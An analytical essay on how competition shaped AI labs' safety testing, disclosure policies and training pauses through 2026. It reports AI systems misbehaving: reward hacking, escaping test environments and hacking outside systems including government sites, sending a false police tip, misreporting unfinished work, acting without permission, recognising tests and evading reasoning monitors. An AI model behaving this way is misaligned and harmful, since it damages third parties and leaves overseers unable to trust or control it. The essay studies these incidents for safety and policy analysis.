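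However, other things also changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 was a bigger jump in ability, so it needed more study, and by the time of GPT-4o, OpenAI had a mass-market product and investors who expected it to grow. The long lead also didn't guarantee caution. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before the official release, hoping to take users from Google, and the chatbot insulted and threatened some users.

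How much a shorter test misses depends on how testers find things. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat testing as a search for the most dangerous thing a model can do. If tests are equally sensitive to every level of danger, their formula becomes:

chance of missing a crossed danger threshold = e^(−sensitivity × distance past the threshold)

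Suppose six months of tests would have a 90 percent chance of catching a model that has crossed a threshold, and that this chance is proportional to testing time.

| Testing time | Chance of catching the danger |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 90% |
| 3 months | 68% |
| 1 month | 32% |
| 1 week | 8% |

Automated tests weaken the second assumption, because computers can do in a day testing that used to take people weeks. These tests help less with dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for, and a week of testing would have missed anything that GPT-4's testers found only in their third month.

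The newspaper accounts rely on people who were worried enough to talk to reporters. Employees rarely go to the press when testing goes well, so the accounts probably make OpenAI look more rushed than it usually was.

OpenAI has since moved some of its testing earlier. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment tests that can block a model before OpenAI's own staff use it. These tests matter more for takeoff than those run before a public release.

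### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Developers usually publish a *system card* or *model card* that reports a new model's safety test results when they release it. OpenAI published GPT-4o's card in August 2024, almost three months after the launch. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying the model was not among the most capable. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

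When a company reports its tests late, outsiders can't object until people are already using the model, though the tests themselves may have been timely and sound. Competition may explain some of the delays, since writing up tests takes time that a company could spend on its next release. Other explanations are possible too, since Google had called its first release experimental, and companies easily put off a report that no law requires.

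Laws now require some of these reports. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety summary when they release a new frontier model, and the EU has its own reporting rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices match both. Companies therefore have a reason to report on time whatever their rivals do, though these laws only set a common rule on disclosure and don't limit how fast anyone moves.

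### Checks that fell behind at Anthropic

Much of a model's later training is *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks in artificial environments and earns rewards for good results. If a flaw in an environment lets the model earn the reward by cheating, the training teaches it to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that by spring the company was producing these environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but people had to judge each one and couldn't keep up. In some runs, the company had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

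Anthropic lost time correcting some of these problems. In February its staff noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April they stopped all changes to the training environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. In the same period, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

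To see what the flaws could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get a higher score. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same way went as far. The experiment is good evidence that hurried checking during training can produce dangerous behaviour later, and more convincing because the company is describing its own failure.

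Still, Anthropic reported both the failure and the repair. It says the repair probably prevented worse incidents, though no one outside the company can confirm this. It doesn't say whether the month-long freeze delayed a model. It concedes that reviewers kept dismissing some warnings as false alarms and that the remaining flaws may have contributed to the July incidents.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

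In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that determines which safeguards a dangerous model needs, saying that it may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it added little to the overall risk, and its safeguards would have to remain stronger than the rival's. The critic Gary Marcus warned that the clause pointed towards a race to the bottom (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

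The conditions are stricter than that criticism suggests, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Because the companies compare themselves with a careless rival, one reckless developer could lower the standard for every company with such a clause. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar allowance since October 2024.

OpenAI has had a chance to use its clause, because in September 2026 Zhipu's freely downloadable GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. But OpenAI was tightening its own safeguards against hacking that month, so the clause does not seem to have mattered so far.

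Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, whatever its competitors did. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace.

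Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promises binding only Anthropic made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company couldn't provide the strongest safeguards without help from governments. Anthropic replaced the old promise with regular public reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals.

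The company itself therefore gives rivalry as its reason, and its rivals were close. Anthropic and OpenAI had released competing models on the same day earlier that month. The argument also has some theoretical support. In Gan's model, if one company delays by two months while two others race, the chance of catastrophe falls by only about one percentage point. But the argument is convenient for a company that wants to stay in front, and the promise lapses when rivals are close, which is when it would have mattered most.

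According to TIME, Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. No other leading company has promised to use its lead this way. The promise sets no minimum lead, and Anthropic's own leaders decide whether both conditions hold.

The written policies were poor predictors of what the companies did next. Within six months of these changes, Anthropic and OpenAI had each paused some training, although neither had made a promise that required it.

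### Earlier models that companies held back

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger and larger versions over almost nine months, ending with the full one in November. By then two graduate students had built and released their own copy, which showed how soon others could undo the effect of withholding a model. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, because it had no product to sell.

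Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it chose to use the model for safety research first, and released it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. During the delay, in November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and won a mass market that Anthropic might have reached first.

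This is the most deliberate case of a company giving up a commercial lead for safety. It is weaker evidence that a company would give up a lead in capability, since OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and may already have been ahead. Anthropic was also a small research company at the time, with few customers and no public shareholders to disappoint.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that on May 28 the company said better safeguards would let it sell models of that level to all customers within weeks. Its customers had Claude Fable 5 by June 12. Anthropic gave up about two months of public sales while OpenAI was selling a model nearly as good at hacking. The delay lost Anthropic customers, but probably little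 or none of its lead in capability, because it could keep using Mythos itself.

Governments have caused other delays, which can look like restraint from outside but don't show what a company would do by choice. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer until July 1, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says was the only way to comply immediately. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that later in June the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually and approved access customer by customer.

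### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then found that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies stopped some of their training, though no law required it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28. If that hold began when OpenAI disclosed the hack in the second half of July, it lasted four to six weeks. Engineers used the time to isolate the test environments, expand monitoring and gather more evidence that the models were aligned.

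OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the hack, one part of that work, cost an estimated $4 million to $15 million. The lost training time probably cost far more, but OpenAI hasn't given a figure for it.

OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 it said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework, and released the model 27 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests without some of the usual safeguards.

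| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task | 56% | 0% |
| Refused forbidden hacking requests from people trying to trick it | 59% | 91.5% |

These are large improvements, but the delay was not their only cause. OpenAI attributes the model's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which began well before the pause. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a score of zero on a test designed after a famous incident is weaker evidence than it seems.

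In mid-August, Anthropic published a 186-page report saying that, with the safeguards it described, the company had no need to pause its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's announcement four days later. But on August 31, Anthropic revealed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the July incidents, and that some were still switched off. The two companies' mid-August statements alone therefore gave a misleading picture of how much they differed.

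### The model that OpenAI didn't release

On September 28 OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue a task or use outside tools without asking permission. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

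The week before, OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On the day it dropped the model, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

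OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, between 17 and 47 days after the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch it. Even this may overstate the delay, because the company had expected its next models to be more capable anyway. It also kept selling new products in the meantime. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that two smaller GPT-6 models had come out the week before, and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol later went on sale as planned.

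OpenAI lost ground in that period. GPT-6 Astra remained its best public model for 75 days, and on November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored five points higher on Epoch's index. That gap equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. Dropping one model explains only part of the gap, since nobody knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the replacement did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two "blocker deception" tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), it more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had stopped it from doing its job. OpenAI says extra instructions in its coding tool greatly reduce the problem.

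It is unclear how firm the standard is. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it wasn't always honest about its work, and seven weeks later released a model that had become less honest about its work in two tests. The second model's fault may well have been milder, but outsiders can't check this without the first model's scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also highlights the system card's finding that the new model showed more signs of knowing when someone was testing it. In some tests, it was better at getting past monitors that read its reasoning. Its good scores are therefore less reassuring than the same scores from an earlier model would be.

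OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The release dates are roughly consistent with this. Less than two months separated its main models of March and April, and about two and a half months separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. But larger models also take longer to build, and the summer's gap included a delay the government had requested.

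### Why the companies held back

Companies that were nearly level with their rivals still stopped to do safety work. The Armstrong model doesn't predict this when losing the race is as bad for a company as a disaster. The table shows how close the nearest rival was in four of the cases and what else pushed the company to act.

| Action | Time lost | Nearest rival | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
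| OpenAI pauses training and slows GPT-6 Astra, July to September | 2 weeks for most of the paused training, 4 to 6 for the largest run | Anthropic, about level and also pausing | The Hugging Face hack, resignations, a senator's threat |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training, August | Several weeks | OpenAI, about level and also pausing | Its own models' break-ins, the employees' petition |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra, September | 2 to 7 weeks | Anthropic, level and then ahead | A White House meeting the next day |
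| Anthropic suspends internet access in tests, October | No known delay to a release | OpenAI, about level | Incidents on government websites, criticism from police |

The two companies paused at about the same time, so neither fell far behind the other. The hacks affected both companies and, for a few weeks, worked like a weak shared rule. But neither company had promised the other anything, and Google and the Chinese developers were free to continue.

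Politics may also have influenced OpenAI. TechSpot points out that the company announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action against companies that refused to slow down. In September, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump and signed the White House Accord. The timing fits a political motive, but OpenAI also had test results that justified the decision, and a company that wanted only to impress politicians could have made a smaller gesture than giving up its best new model.

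Employees put pressure on the companies. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had left by August, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone if the company hadn't paused. Competition for staff favours caution here, because skilled people who think their employer is reckless can easily find work with a rival.

Financial pressure could have encouraged or discouraged a pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. New investors dislike both delays and scandals. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11 the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because GPT-6 Astra was using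 so much of its capacity. A pause costs a company less when it is short of computing power, because it can use the idle training chips to serve paying customers.

Legal risk is another possible reason. A company whose software breaks into other organisations' computers may face lawsuits or prosecution even if it didn't intend the break-in. Neither company has given this as a reason, but few companies would do so while they could still be sued or prosecuted.

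Anthropic's decision in October to cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations shows how several motives can overlap. On October 9 it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In one case a model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, while the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip unacceptable. The cutoff that followed made Anthropic's tests somewhat less realistic, since an agent that will use the internet behaves most naturally with access to it. The company kept competing, and released Fable 5.2 a month later.

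In all these cases, outsiders could see the failure or customers would soon have noticed it. Companies that get hacked complain, as do users whose assistant lies about finishing a job. Tsoy's model suggests that companies will fix such faults even when they compete hard, but a scheming AI might cause no complaints for them to act on.

Nobody can say how the companies would have acted without rivals, because all of them have had rivals since the year GPT-4 was the leading model. Hill and Stein could compare biologists who faced more competition with others who faced less, but there are only a few AI companies, and all are in the same race. The companies also mostly choose what to reveal, and they rarely disclose that a test was too short, though they do announce their pauses. Gizmodo takes the sceptical view that they pay lip service to a slowdown while continuing to train and release models,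 and in the summer of 2026 they did both, although their pauses were real.

### How much of a lead these delays would use

If OpenAI had been two months ahead in July, a complete stop of four to six weeks would have used between half and three-quarters of its lead. Its actual pause would have used less, because other research and product work continued. A company with a two-month lead can therefore take one such pause without losing its lead, but probably not two, while one with a two-year lead could take more than a dozen.

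The permanent costs could matter more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it watches. This is one of the few real measurements of a safety tax. Suppose the whole of a developer's research paid that tax and it couldn't get more chips. It would then work at this fraction of its former speed:

1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83

It would lose one month of its lead every six months to a rival that did no monitoring, so a two-month lead would last a year. The real loss should be smaller, because training also includes work that doesn't need this monitoring and Anthropic has built similar monitors, which slow it down somewhat too.

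Greenblatt and Larsen predict that companies will build systems well past the point where they should have paused. In the summer of 2026, two companies voluntarily stopped some of their most valuable training, which is modest evidence against the most pessimistic version of that forecast. But the pause in Greenblatt and Larsen's plan would come when AI could take over AI research, would use most of the company's lead, and might have to begin without a public incident to justify it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the 2026 pauses were a good first step but that ad hoc decisions to slow down were not enough.

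The companies now say they can't do much more alone. Anthropic wants the whole industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. OpenAI proposed shared safety thresholds around the start of December and argued that a company that holds back alone loses ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both statements may be sincere, but they give each company a reason to keep going until the others agree to stop.

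Anthropic's narrower promise, to delay if it leads the race and the risk is significant, may be the first to be tested. Its Fable 5.2 had the highest score on Epoch's index when it came out on November 9, ten days before the company's shares began trading. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Anthropic did not announce a delay in those eight days, and outsiders can't tell whether its leaders thought the risk was too small or the lead too short.
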